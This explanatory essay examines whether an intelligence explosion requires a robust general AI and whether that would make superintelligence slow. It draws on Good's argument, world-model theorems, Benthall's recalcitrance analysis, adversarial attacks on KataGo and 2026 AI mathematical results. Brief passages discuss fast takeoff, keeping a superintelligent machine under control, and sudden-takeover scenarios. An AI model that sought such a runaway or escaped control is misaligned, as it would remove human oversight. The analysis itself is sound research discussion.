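# Does an Intelligence Explosion Depend on Robust General AI, and Would That Make It Slow?

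## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that years of progress happen in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good named it and gave the standard argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

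Most people know little of the paper beyond that paragraph. The blogger jefftk (2026), who had only seen those few lines cited, read the whole paper and wrote about it in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which jefftk takes to mean that Good feared people would otherwise kill themselves off. In the famous paragraph, Good writes that the machine will be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

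Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument implicitly assumes that the process repeats, with each system building a better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, recast the process as "cognitive reinvestment", in which intelligence is used to produce more intelligence, much as a business reinvests its profits. But Good doesn't say in his paragraph how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and he would need to know both to justify the word "unquestionably".

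Good starts from a machine that beats everyone at everything, yet the only ability his inference uses is skill at designing machines. That step would work just as well for a system that outclassed every AI researcher but was bad at diplomacy. Some people reply that so clever a machine would first need broad, dependable competence, which takes a long time to build. Much of this dispute is about whether anything could have the design skill without most of the others.

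### Terms

People who argue about this often leave their definitions unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76 percent rested on at least one unstated premise, and speakers left about 40 percent of their definitional premises implicit. The table defines the terms used in the rest of the discussion.

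| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | An AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as a capable person | One system that could replace both a firm's accountant and its lawyer |
| Superintelligence | An AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains | A system well ahead of the leading specialists in physics, law and military planning alike |
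| Narrow superintelligence | Performance far above the best humans in one domain or a few | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go and nothing else |
| Generality | The range of different tasks a system can do | A language model that translates and writes code has more of it than a chess engine |
| Robustness | How well performance holds up across repeated tries, small variations and unfamiliar situations | A driving system that copes with a familiar road and with the same road under snow |
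| Robust general model | A system that has both generality and robustness | A machine counterpart to the colleague who can take over almost any job in the office and rarely needs checking |
| World model | Information inside an agent that predicts what its actions will do to its environment; a component of the agent, not the whole system | A robot's estimate of where a cup will land if the robot lets go |
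| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones | A model writes training code that makes its successor better at writing training code |
| Intelligence explosion | A large AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less | Five years of advances, at the earlier pace, arrive within six months |
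| Software intelligence explosion | An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms, data and training methods, without growth in computing hardware | The same thing happens in a laboratory that buys no new chips |
| Verifiable task | A task whose result a computer can check quickly and automatically | Writing a proof in a formal language that a proof checker accepts or rejects |
| Returns to research effort (r) | A measure of whether growth in AI research labour outruns the rising difficulty of new ideas; above 1, progress accelerates | Research labour doubles while new ideas become only half as hard again to find, so r is above 1 |
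| Generation time | The time one cycle of self-improvement takes, from one system to the improved system it helped to build | A model helps to build a successor that is ready nine months later |
| Discontinuity | A jump well above the earlier trend, measured in years of past progress gained at once | One release that brings ten years' worth of progress overnight |

The distance between AGI and superintelligence depends on how each term is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. One scheme it describes divides general intelligence into ten domains taken from the psychology of human ability, and scores GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent, with serious weakness in long-term memory. Newer systems have since overtaken both models, but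 the unevenness still matters because an average score conceals which abilities are missing.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's tentative definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set a much higher bar. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. They concede that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably count as superintelligent too. Someone who uses this looser standard will expect superintelligence much sooner after AGI than someone who uses the strict one, even if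 they agree about the technology.

### The argument, premise by premise

The opposing argument seems to have no standard published statement. People make parts of it in passing, and the version below is a reconstruction.

- Premise 1: Any superintelligent agent must rest on a robust general model.
- Premise 2: No intelligence explosion can start before such a model exists.
- Premise 3: Such a model is acquired gradually.
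- Conclusion A: An intelligence explosion is less likely than people often fear.
- Conclusion B: Superintelligence emerges slowly.

The most similar published arguments are in the catalogue that Koçak and colleagues compiled. Two podcast guests reasoned that developers will build advanced AI step by step, learning and adding controls as they go, so a sudden takeover is unlikely. Another said that improving one part of a complex system creates bottlenecks elsewhere, and pointed to science, which consumes exponentially more resources for linear growth in output. A fourth guest expected superintelligence to come *before* robustness, which contradicts premise 1, but was still reassured because such a fragile system would need people to keep it running. This is too small a group to show how common any of these views is, but it does show that people can reach similar reassurance from opposite premises.

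Each premise has some support. The case for premise 1 is that an agent acting in the world will meet situations nobody prepared it for, and rivals will look for its weaknesses. If it breaks down whenever they find one, it seems wrong to call it "superintelligent".

Premise 2 draws on the fact that research projects take many steps. A system that gets each step right nine times in ten and never notices its own mistakes will complete twenty steps in a row about 12 percent of the time, and a loop in which machines improve machines has far more than twenty steps. The classic picture of the explosion also begins at roughly the human level. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes people creating general ability at about their own level, and that creation then creating something higher. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) relays a question from the computer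 scientist Toby Walsh, who asks why the human level should be a special threshold. Walsh meant this as an objection to believers in the explosion, but it is just as much a problem for anyone who holds premise 2.

Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency (reductions in the computation needed for a given result) to many small changes. They attribute less to breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. This supports premise 3 as a description of the recent past, when people did nearly all the research.

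The conclusions go further than the premises do. Premise 2 implies that an explosion would be delayed, but a delay alone doesn't make it less probable. Conclusion A therefore needs a further assumption, such as that governments will use the delay or that nobody will ever build a robust general model. Conclusion B also needs one, because premise 3 covers progress up to a robust general model but not the pace after that. The argument tends to include an answer about what must exist before a runaway could start, but only an assumption about how fast things would then move.

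### What "depends on" can mean

The argument is appealing partly because "depends on", or "rests on", can refer to definitions, order in time, or what a job requires.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as general, so they exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) because each is superhuman in only one domain. This definition makes at least the generality part of premise 1 true without any measurement, but it doesn't imply that superintelligence would take a long time to reach. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. Suppose a system is far above the best people in nine domains out of ten and well below average in the tenth. When it reaches an ordinary standard in the tenth, it becomes an AGI and is already most of the way to superintelligence.

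Which would come first, general AI or an intelligence explosion, is a separate question from whether one depends on the other. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), a paper on AI and legal reasoning, describes several orders that people have proposed. Human-level AI may have to come before an explosion. An explosion may instead start from AI well below human level and pass that level without pausing. Superintelligence may also arrive with only a muted explosion, or none at all. Even if we knew the order, that would not show that the earlier development was necessary for the later one. For example, computers beat the world chess champion long before they could write a passable essay, but they did not need to master chess to write one.

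Premise 2 must be read in the remaining sense, that some part of AI research is impossible without robust general ability. This is an empirical claim that someone could check task by task. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and lists cases that have already happened: AI systems have found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks (2016), devised a more efficient way to multiply matrices (2022), and more recently written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. The 2016 and 2022 systems were narrow tools, so recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense began without a robust general model. But an intelligence explosion requires much more, and Ord's definition deliberately includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. The real dispute is over how much of the work AI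 must take over before an explosion begins. One position in that dispute is Eric Drexler's suggestion, reported by Everitt and colleagues, that a collection of AI tools could become superhuman at AI research without containing an agent.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, though a listener who accepts premise 1 as a matter of definition may think it does. A definition of superintelligence does not determine which abilities are needed to improve a training algorithm.

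### What "sudden" can mean

Conclusion B denies that superintelligence will come suddenly, but "sudden" is no clearer than "depends". *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the approach to AGI, says that people often confuse discontinuous progress with progress that is fast but continuous. A rising growth rate is a third idea that should be distinguished from both.

An intelligence explosion is fast in the simplest sense if little calendar time passes between AGI and superintelligence. This sense matters most to anyone who hopes to use that time to prepare.

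A discontinuity is a jump away from the earlier trend, and it could happen before AGI arrives, when it arrives or afterwards. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists the intelligence explosion as one argument for expecting a discontinuity. The argument starts from the claim that intelligence improves many things, but human brains, its main source, are arguably not improved much themselves.

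Under exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year. If the factor itself keeps growing, the growth is faster than exponential, though Ord shows that only some curves of this type reach infinity at a fixed date. A claim that the growth rate is rising describes the shape of the curve, which depends on the scale used to measure the quantity. Everitt and colleagues note in their summary of Walsh's objections that growth that looks exponential on one scale looks like a straight line on a logarithmic one. The time between two agreed milestones is the same on any scale.

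A small calculation shows how the three differ. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms running on it, has been growing about tenfold a year. Here, one "old year" of progress means one such tenfold increase. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence lies seven old years beyond AGI and that the pace doubles every quarter once AGI exists.

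| Quarter after AGI | Pace compared with the old trend | Old years gained | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 times | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 times | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 times | 4.0 | 7.5 |

The total passes seven between eleven and twelve months after AGI. Effective compute rises by about 11 percent on the fastest days of the year, compared with 0.6 percent on an ordinary day under the old trend, so a daily chart would show a steep curve without any jumps.

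Suppose instead that a single discovery brings three years' worth of progress at the old pace overnight, and the old pace then resumes. Despite this large discontinuity, superintelligence takes four years to arrive, roughly four times as long as on the smooth path. If the pace rises to seven times the old one and stays there, superintelligence arrives in exactly one year, with no jump in capability and no further rise in the growth rate after the initial increase. Premise 3, which says that the foundation comes gradually, rules out a discontinuity at most. Conclusion B needs a long interval, and the table shows that a rise can be gradual without taking long.

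Real forecasts also mix the senses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it was much less weird than one might expect. The same essay predicts that the 2030s will probably be wildly different from any earlier time. Altman uses "gentle" to describe how the change feels to people living through it, and change can feel gentle while being very fast. At the other extreme, *Foom & Doom 1* defends a scenario in which superintelligence appears in a world much like today's and utterly unprepared for it. It adds that "foom", slang for such an abrupt rise, does not require recursive self-improvement. Proving that no self-improvement loop will ever run away would therefore not rule out that scenario.

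## World models: what an agent with broad abilities must have learned

Premise 1, that any superintelligent agent must rest on a robust general model, is partly true by definition, but a definition can't show what a machine has to learn. Since 2024, mathematical results about world models have begun to show what it must learn. The main result is that an agent able to reach many different goals over many steps must have an accurate world model.

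Researchers had long disagreed about whether intelligence requires a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need an internal picture of its surroundings. Many later systems seemed to support his view, because they handle a wide range of tasks without being given a separate component for prediction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is general enough learns a world model anyway, however its designers built and trained it.

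### States, goals and failure rates

Richens and colleagues describe the environment as a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. For example, a robot that reaches for a cup might grasp it with probability 0.9 and knock it over with probability 0.1. The full list of these probabilities is enough to simulate the environment. In the theorem, a world model is a close approximation to this list. They assume that the agent sees the whole state at every step, that the probabilities never change, and that some series of actions leads from any state to any other.

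The simplest goal is to bring about some state, either at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be arranged in a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of sub-goals it contains, or offered as alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine, which takes a fixed series of actions that must each have the right outcome, or find an engineer and report the fault. This is a composite goal, and a good robot picks the alternative more likely to work.

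The agent may fall short of the best possible strategy by up to a fraction δ, called its failure rate. If the best strategy reaches a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 72 percent of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every composite goal up to depth n.

### How choices give away probabilities

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the robot is to grasp the cup. The observer can't look inside the robot but can set it goals. One goal is to attempt the grasp fifty times and either succeed at most thirty times or succeed more than thirty times. The robot must choose one alternative with its first action, say by pressing a left or a right button. After that it can only carry out the attempts, so it can improve its chance of meeting the goal only by choosing the likelier alternative.

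The observer repeats this with every threshold from zero to fifty. A competent robot bets on "more than" when the threshold is low and on "at most" when it is high, switching near the median number of successes. If the true probability is 0.9, the robot switches at about 45, and the observer divides 45 by 50 to estimate the probability. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much, because far from the median the wrong bet would fail much more often than the right one. The observer can do the same for every combination of state, action and next state to recover the whole list.

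Each attempt involves two sub-goals, getting into position and producing the outcome, and the button adds one more. Fifty attempts therefore make a goal of depth 101. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table applies this formula to a few cases.

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
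|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 901 | 0.9 | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 22,001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

In the first row, an agent that does nearly as well as possible on goals of about a hundred steps must have learned enough to estimate a probability of 0.5 as somewhere between 0.425 and 0.575. More surprisingly, the third row shows that an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must have learned the probability just as accurately, provided it meets that standard on goals nine times as long.

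The requirement to meet the standard on *every* goal looks unrealistic, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that don't meet it. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions and trained agents on varying amounts of random experience. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the accuracy of the models recovered from them. The models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank with goal depth at about the rate in the formula. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a version of the theorem for agents that only do well on average over the test goals and that choose partly at random.

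The theorem does not cover an agent that is perfect at goals for the next step but at nothing longer. Such an agent only has to pick the best action, which may succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten, so its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. A system that answers isolated questions could therefore be very useful without having a world model in this sense. If someone links many such systems together and the combination reliably completes long projects, the theorem applies to the combination.

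### Rare events

In the fourth row of the table, the largest possible error, 0.015, is bigger than the probability itself, so the estimate could be zero. This is because an event with a 1 percent chance has about a 60 percent chance of never occurring in fifty attempts. The best bet is therefore "at most zero", which is also what an agent would bet if it treated the event as impossible. In tests of this length, nobody could tell a perfectly informed agent from one that ignores every outcome with a probability below about 1.4 percent.

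Richens and colleagues accept that agents with a limited planning horizon or a less than optimal strategy need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. The accuracy required of the model rises slowly as goals get deeper. Goals must be about 22,000 steps deep before they require an agent to know a 1 percent chance to within a tenth of its value, and about ten times deeper for an event ten times rarer.

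This matters because robustness is largely about unusual events. Suppose a warehouse robot treats a mishap that happens on 1 percent of moves as impossible. Over 500 moves, it has a more than 99 percent chance of at least one such mishap. A dropped box would barely affect its record, but a fire would be serious however well the earlier moves had gone. The theorem shows that broad competence requires knowledge of how the world usually behaves, which is the generality half of a "robust general model". It gives much less support to the robustness half, except for agents that succeed at extremely long tasks.

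### Changed conditions

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), deals directly with robustness. It concerns an agent that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, from partial information and then receives a score. Somebody changes the conditions, for example by fixing a variable at one value, shifting it or adding noise to it. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions, and it must still decide almost as well as possible.

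Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can do this for a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of which things influence which, and how strongly. Their method resembles the cup test. They blend two changes in varying proportions and use the points where the agent's decision flips to work out the causal structure behind the score. If the agent's decisions are perfect, they can reconstruct the whole structure in almost all cases. If the decisions are slightly worse than perfect, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss some weak causal links.

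Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. If the treatment lowers fever, a doctor who knows only that fever and infection go together will find the patients' normal temperatures reassuring. A doctor who knows that infection causes fever, and that the treatment suppresses fever, will realize that the patients may still be infected. A medical AI needs the same causal knowledge to cope with such a move.

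Richens and colleagues point out that coping with a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Someone who can predict how two quantities will change together may not know which one drives the other. They can plan well until something interferes with one of the two. A system can therefore be quite general but have little robustness.

The 2024 theorem assumes that an agent is robust to changes in every variable in its environment, which no doctor could be. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal model. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to agents that act on the world, which is the case that matters for superintelligence.

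### From the theorems to premise 1

A defender of premise 1 can now argue that a superintelligent agent must have an accurate model of the real world, because on almost any definition it would be able to pursue long and varied goals there. Such a model is hard to learn, and Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning how the world works, and possibly much harder. They add that where nobody can learn this in advance, the agent will have to learn while it acts, and can then learn no faster than it can interact with its surroundings. If so, the defender can conclude that superintelligence requires the slow work of finding out about the world.

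Much of this is right, but it doesn't establish that the model has to come first. Both theorems assume competence and conclude that the agent has a model. A triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles, yet nobody has to make the angles before the sides. An agent may likewise acquire its world model while becoming competent, as the agents in the 20-state experiment did. The theorems therefore support premise 1 if "rest on" means "contain", but not if it means that a finished foundation must be in place before anything superhuman can appear.

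The theorems also apply only to the environment in which the agent is competent. Nayebi stresses that no such result can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A system that works entirely inside a computer cluster would need an accurate model of code, chips and training runs, but it could know nothing about diplomacy or the weather. So even a proof that competence requires a world model would not settle how much of the world that model must cover.

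An agent with a single goal may need to learn very little about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much one can learn about an unknown environment from a strategy that is optimal for one fixed reward. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, the answer is exactly n log m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. (A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) For an environment with 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description takes 1,900 separate probabilities. This helps explain how a machine can play one game at a superhuman level without having learned anything else.

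A more realistic agent is good at a limited range of things, rather than at one goal or all goals. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that plans well with a restricted set of actions must have an accurate model of what those actions do, though not necessarily of anything else. The paper also shows that a restricted model can work better. In its simulation, a robot arm had to move coloured blocks together, and a language model predicted the result of each move. When the planner considered every possible move, it found no successful plan for three blocks within its limit of four simulated searches. When it considered only the moves that the language model had judged feasible, it needed an average of 2.75 searches, and the arm finished the task in an average of five steps. These averages come from only four runs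 of a toy task, but the reason for the difference is general, because a planner with a limited search budget does better if it ignores most of what could happen.

Real environments also differ from the ones in the proofs, mainly because no agent sees the whole state of the world. Two extensions address this. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that the 2025 theorem still holds for agents that see only part of the state and choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so, as Cifuentes acknowledges, an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may be able to achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world at all.

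Nayebi reached a more modest conclusion for the same situation. An agent that sees only part of the world must remember enough of the past to distinguish any histories that call for different confident predictions. It need not have worked out the hidden mechanism that produces its observations. Partial observation therefore weakens the conclusion without overturning it, because the agent must still be good at predicting what it will see.

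All these theorems assume that the probabilities stay fixed. This is a serious restriction, because an intelligence explosion would change the world in which the agent operates. Rival systems would improve, and companies and governments would react. A model accurate in spring might be badly out of date by autumn, so the agent would have to keep learning. That may support the view that the rise would be slow, but the theorems do not cover it.

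The error bound also doesn't measure how long it takes to learn a world model. Its n counts sub-goals, and no term represents time. An agent might gather the same knowledge through decades of physical trial and error or in an afternoon in a fast simulator. Premise 3, that a robust general model can only be acquired gradually, needs separate evidence about how quickly machines can learn.

### Can a system learn to predict better on its own?

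*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), a reply to Nick Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence, makes the most direct argument that AI systems can't learn quickly by themselves. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If a system puts a share of its own intelligence into the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may rise too. Suppose the effort is always twice the level of intelligence and recalcitrance always equals that level. Intelligence then grows by two units a year at any level, so growth is linear and there is no explosion.

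Economists have tried to determine from data on research whether resistance rises that fast. Benthall approaches the question through theory, by asking how hard it is to get better at prediction. Becoming more intelligent in any field partly means predicting better in that field, so if prediction is hard enough to improve, a system can't cause an intelligence explosion by improving itself.

Benthall's analysis starts from an ideal reasoner that follows the rules of probability. It gives each of a set of hypotheses a starting probability (its "prior") and adjusts these as data come in. The reasoner could improve in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior, but the prior is by definition whatever it assumed before seeing any data, so it has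 no intelligent way to choose a new one. Or it could get better data, which has no fixed limit but requires dealing with the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't get far by rewriting its own code, and that anyone worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and storage, but concedes that the argument isn't decisive.

Benthall holds that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities involved in improving intelligence, and treats this narrowness as an advantage because narrow tasks are easier to analyse. Benthall's argument doesn't rely on premise 2, so a sceptic can doubt the explosion without claiming that broad ability must come first.

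The argument's weakness is that it establishes limits without measuring how far away they are. No computer can exactly calculate the ideal reasoner's probabilities once the hypotheses are rich enough to describe something like a language or an economy. Every real system is therefore well below the limit on accuracy, and most are probably well below the limit on speed. A system could improve enormously before reaching either limit.

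A system can improve without new facts by practicing on problems it makes itself. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers, then try to recover them from the product. It can check any answer with a single multiplication, and it can make millions of such problems. It can practice in much the same way on theorems if it has a proof checker, and on programs if it can test them. The ideal reasoner would gain nothing from this practice, because all the answers already follow from what it knows, but a real system gains a great deal because it has trouble working those answers out. Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against themselves, learning only from the rules and the final score.

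A beginner who has learned the rules of chess can predict exactly what each move will do to the board. In the sense of the 2025 theorem, the beginner has a flawless model of the board, but still loses to a master, who can make better use of the same model. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out good strategies for any well-defined objective without further data. A system that already has such a model can therefore make much better decisions just by improving how it calculates.

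Benthall's argument is much stronger where no computer can check the answer. Practice at proving theorems won't teach a system what a new drug does to the liver or how voters will respond to a tax. The system could build a simulator to practise in, but the simulator would contain the system's own mistakes, which it might learn to exploit. Getting new facts about patients means waiting to see what happens to them. AI research falls in between, because a training run does produce new data and takes computing time rather than years of waiting.

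The need for outside data is thus a better reason to expect that superintelligence in nearly all domains will arrive slowly than to expect that self-improvement can't start. A system could improve rapidly at mathematics and programming while its knowledge of medicine or politics grew only as fast as clinical trials and elections supplied new data.

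## Superhuman systems without robust general ability

A machine that outperforms everyone in a single field isn't a superintelligence, so it isn't a counterexample to premise 1. It can still be evidence against the idea that makes the premise attractive, that abilities far beyond ours develop only from broad, reliable competence. Some machines already have such abilities, and they vary widely in breadth and reliability.

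### Game engines

Chess engines are the simplest case. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest human player. Such a program is superhuman only at choosing moves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the cleverest chess program couldn't find its way to city hall. A self-driving car, in turn, couldn't make a legal chess move even if its camera had a clear view of the board.

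An engine may not even be robust at its own game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into blunders, although amateurs could beat the program itself.

KataGo shows that a system can be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still have a weakness that a determined opponent can exploit every time. A defender of premise 1 can fairly reply that a superintelligent agent would have determined opponents. The defender can add that games are a special case, because they have fixed rules and a final score, and an engine can play millions of them against itself. Proving theorems and diagnosing patients are closer to the open-ended work people associate with superintelligence.

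### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose you have a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and you satisfy the rule if at least one switch is in its named position. 3-SAT is the problem of determining whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Engineers can translate many practical problems into this form, including some in chip design and scheduling.

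The obvious method is to try every setting. Each extra switch doubles the work, so n switches require up to 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers found shortcuts, but all of them still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Many later results about the difficulty of other problems assume that the hypothesis is true.

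In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved them wrong. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes its algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the running time is 2 to the power n · (log log n / √log n). The part in brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c above zero. An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude also found an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), it did so with 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and no human input.

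The models were superhuman at finding a proof that had escaped specialists for 27 years, but they did not become better at solving actual switch puzzles. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and rules), which is more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that existing 3-SAT programs use.

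OpenAI's model was also much worse at explaining its proof than at finding it. Impagliazzo, one of the experts who studied the result before OpenAI published it, called the first version completely unreadable, and his team produced a clearer one, according to Xu (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report for *China Science Daily*. Anthropic's researchers also worked with Claude to improve the presentation of its proof.

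Mathematicians had made similar complaints about hundreds of papers that OpenAI released earlier that month. Fortnow answers in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that people often write bad first drafts too. He adds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, though it may not be as good at finding them. Finding proofs and writing them up are both parts of a mathematician's job, and a system can be far ahead of everyone at one while doing the other poorly.

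### Medical diagnosis

Medicine is a harder test, because no program can confirm a diagnosis the way a proof checker confirms a proof. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

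This is a large lead over the doctors in the study, but narrow superintelligence means performance far above the *best* humans. A generalist would normally send a patient with a very rare disease to a specialist, and the comparison did not include those specialists. The cases were also simulated, while a real patient may forget a symptom, lie about drinking or refuse a test.

Microsoft built MAI-DxO for a narrow purpose, diagnosis, but unlike a chess engine, it drew on a general-purpose language model. In the version Microsoft researchers first described in 2025, the model played a panel of doctors who discussed the case and chose the next test. The system's medical skill came largely from this model, which someone else had trained on a wide range of text.

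### What broad training contributes

A defender of premise 1 has a good reply based on that last point. The game engines were narrow, but the systems that now do superhuman work in mathematics were trained broadly. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.6 models as a general-purpose family for mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and other sciences. On the day it published the 3-SAT result, OpenAI also announced discoveries in harmonic analysis and quantum field theory in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and a machine built for one problem could not have produced all three.

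The content of the proofs also suggests that breadth helps. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Noga Alon, in a comment that OpenAI published, noted that the solution applies fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory to this geometry question. The bibliography of Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT lists 92 works, at least three of them on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system with no obvious connection to switches and rules. A specialist in only one of these fields might never have tried such combinations.

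This is evidence for breadth *within mathematics*. It doesn't show that training on unrelated subjects, such as cookery or diplomacy, makes a model better at proving theorems. To test that, researchers would have to compare a general model with an equally large one trained only on mathematics. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences, alongside its general models, so it evidently expects some gain from specialising.

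Premise 1 therefore contains two claims that need separate evidence:

- **The breadth claim:** superhuman ability at open-ended intellectual work requires broad training.
- **The robustness claim:** superhuman ability at such work requires dependable performance, including on easy or unfamiliar tasks.

The mathematical results of 2026 are consistent with the breadth claim but don't prove it. They are evidence against the robustness claim, at least for work that a computer can check. The theorems about world models suggested a similar division.

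### Dependability on easy questions

To measure how dependable current systems are, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and questions in the same family differ only in details such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture. Each model answered every question six times.

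On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues then used the six answers to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right four times, which takes sixteen correct answers. The five models averaged 86 percent on this stricter measure. The most consistent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven percentage points behind it on a single try but 29 points behind on the stricter measure.

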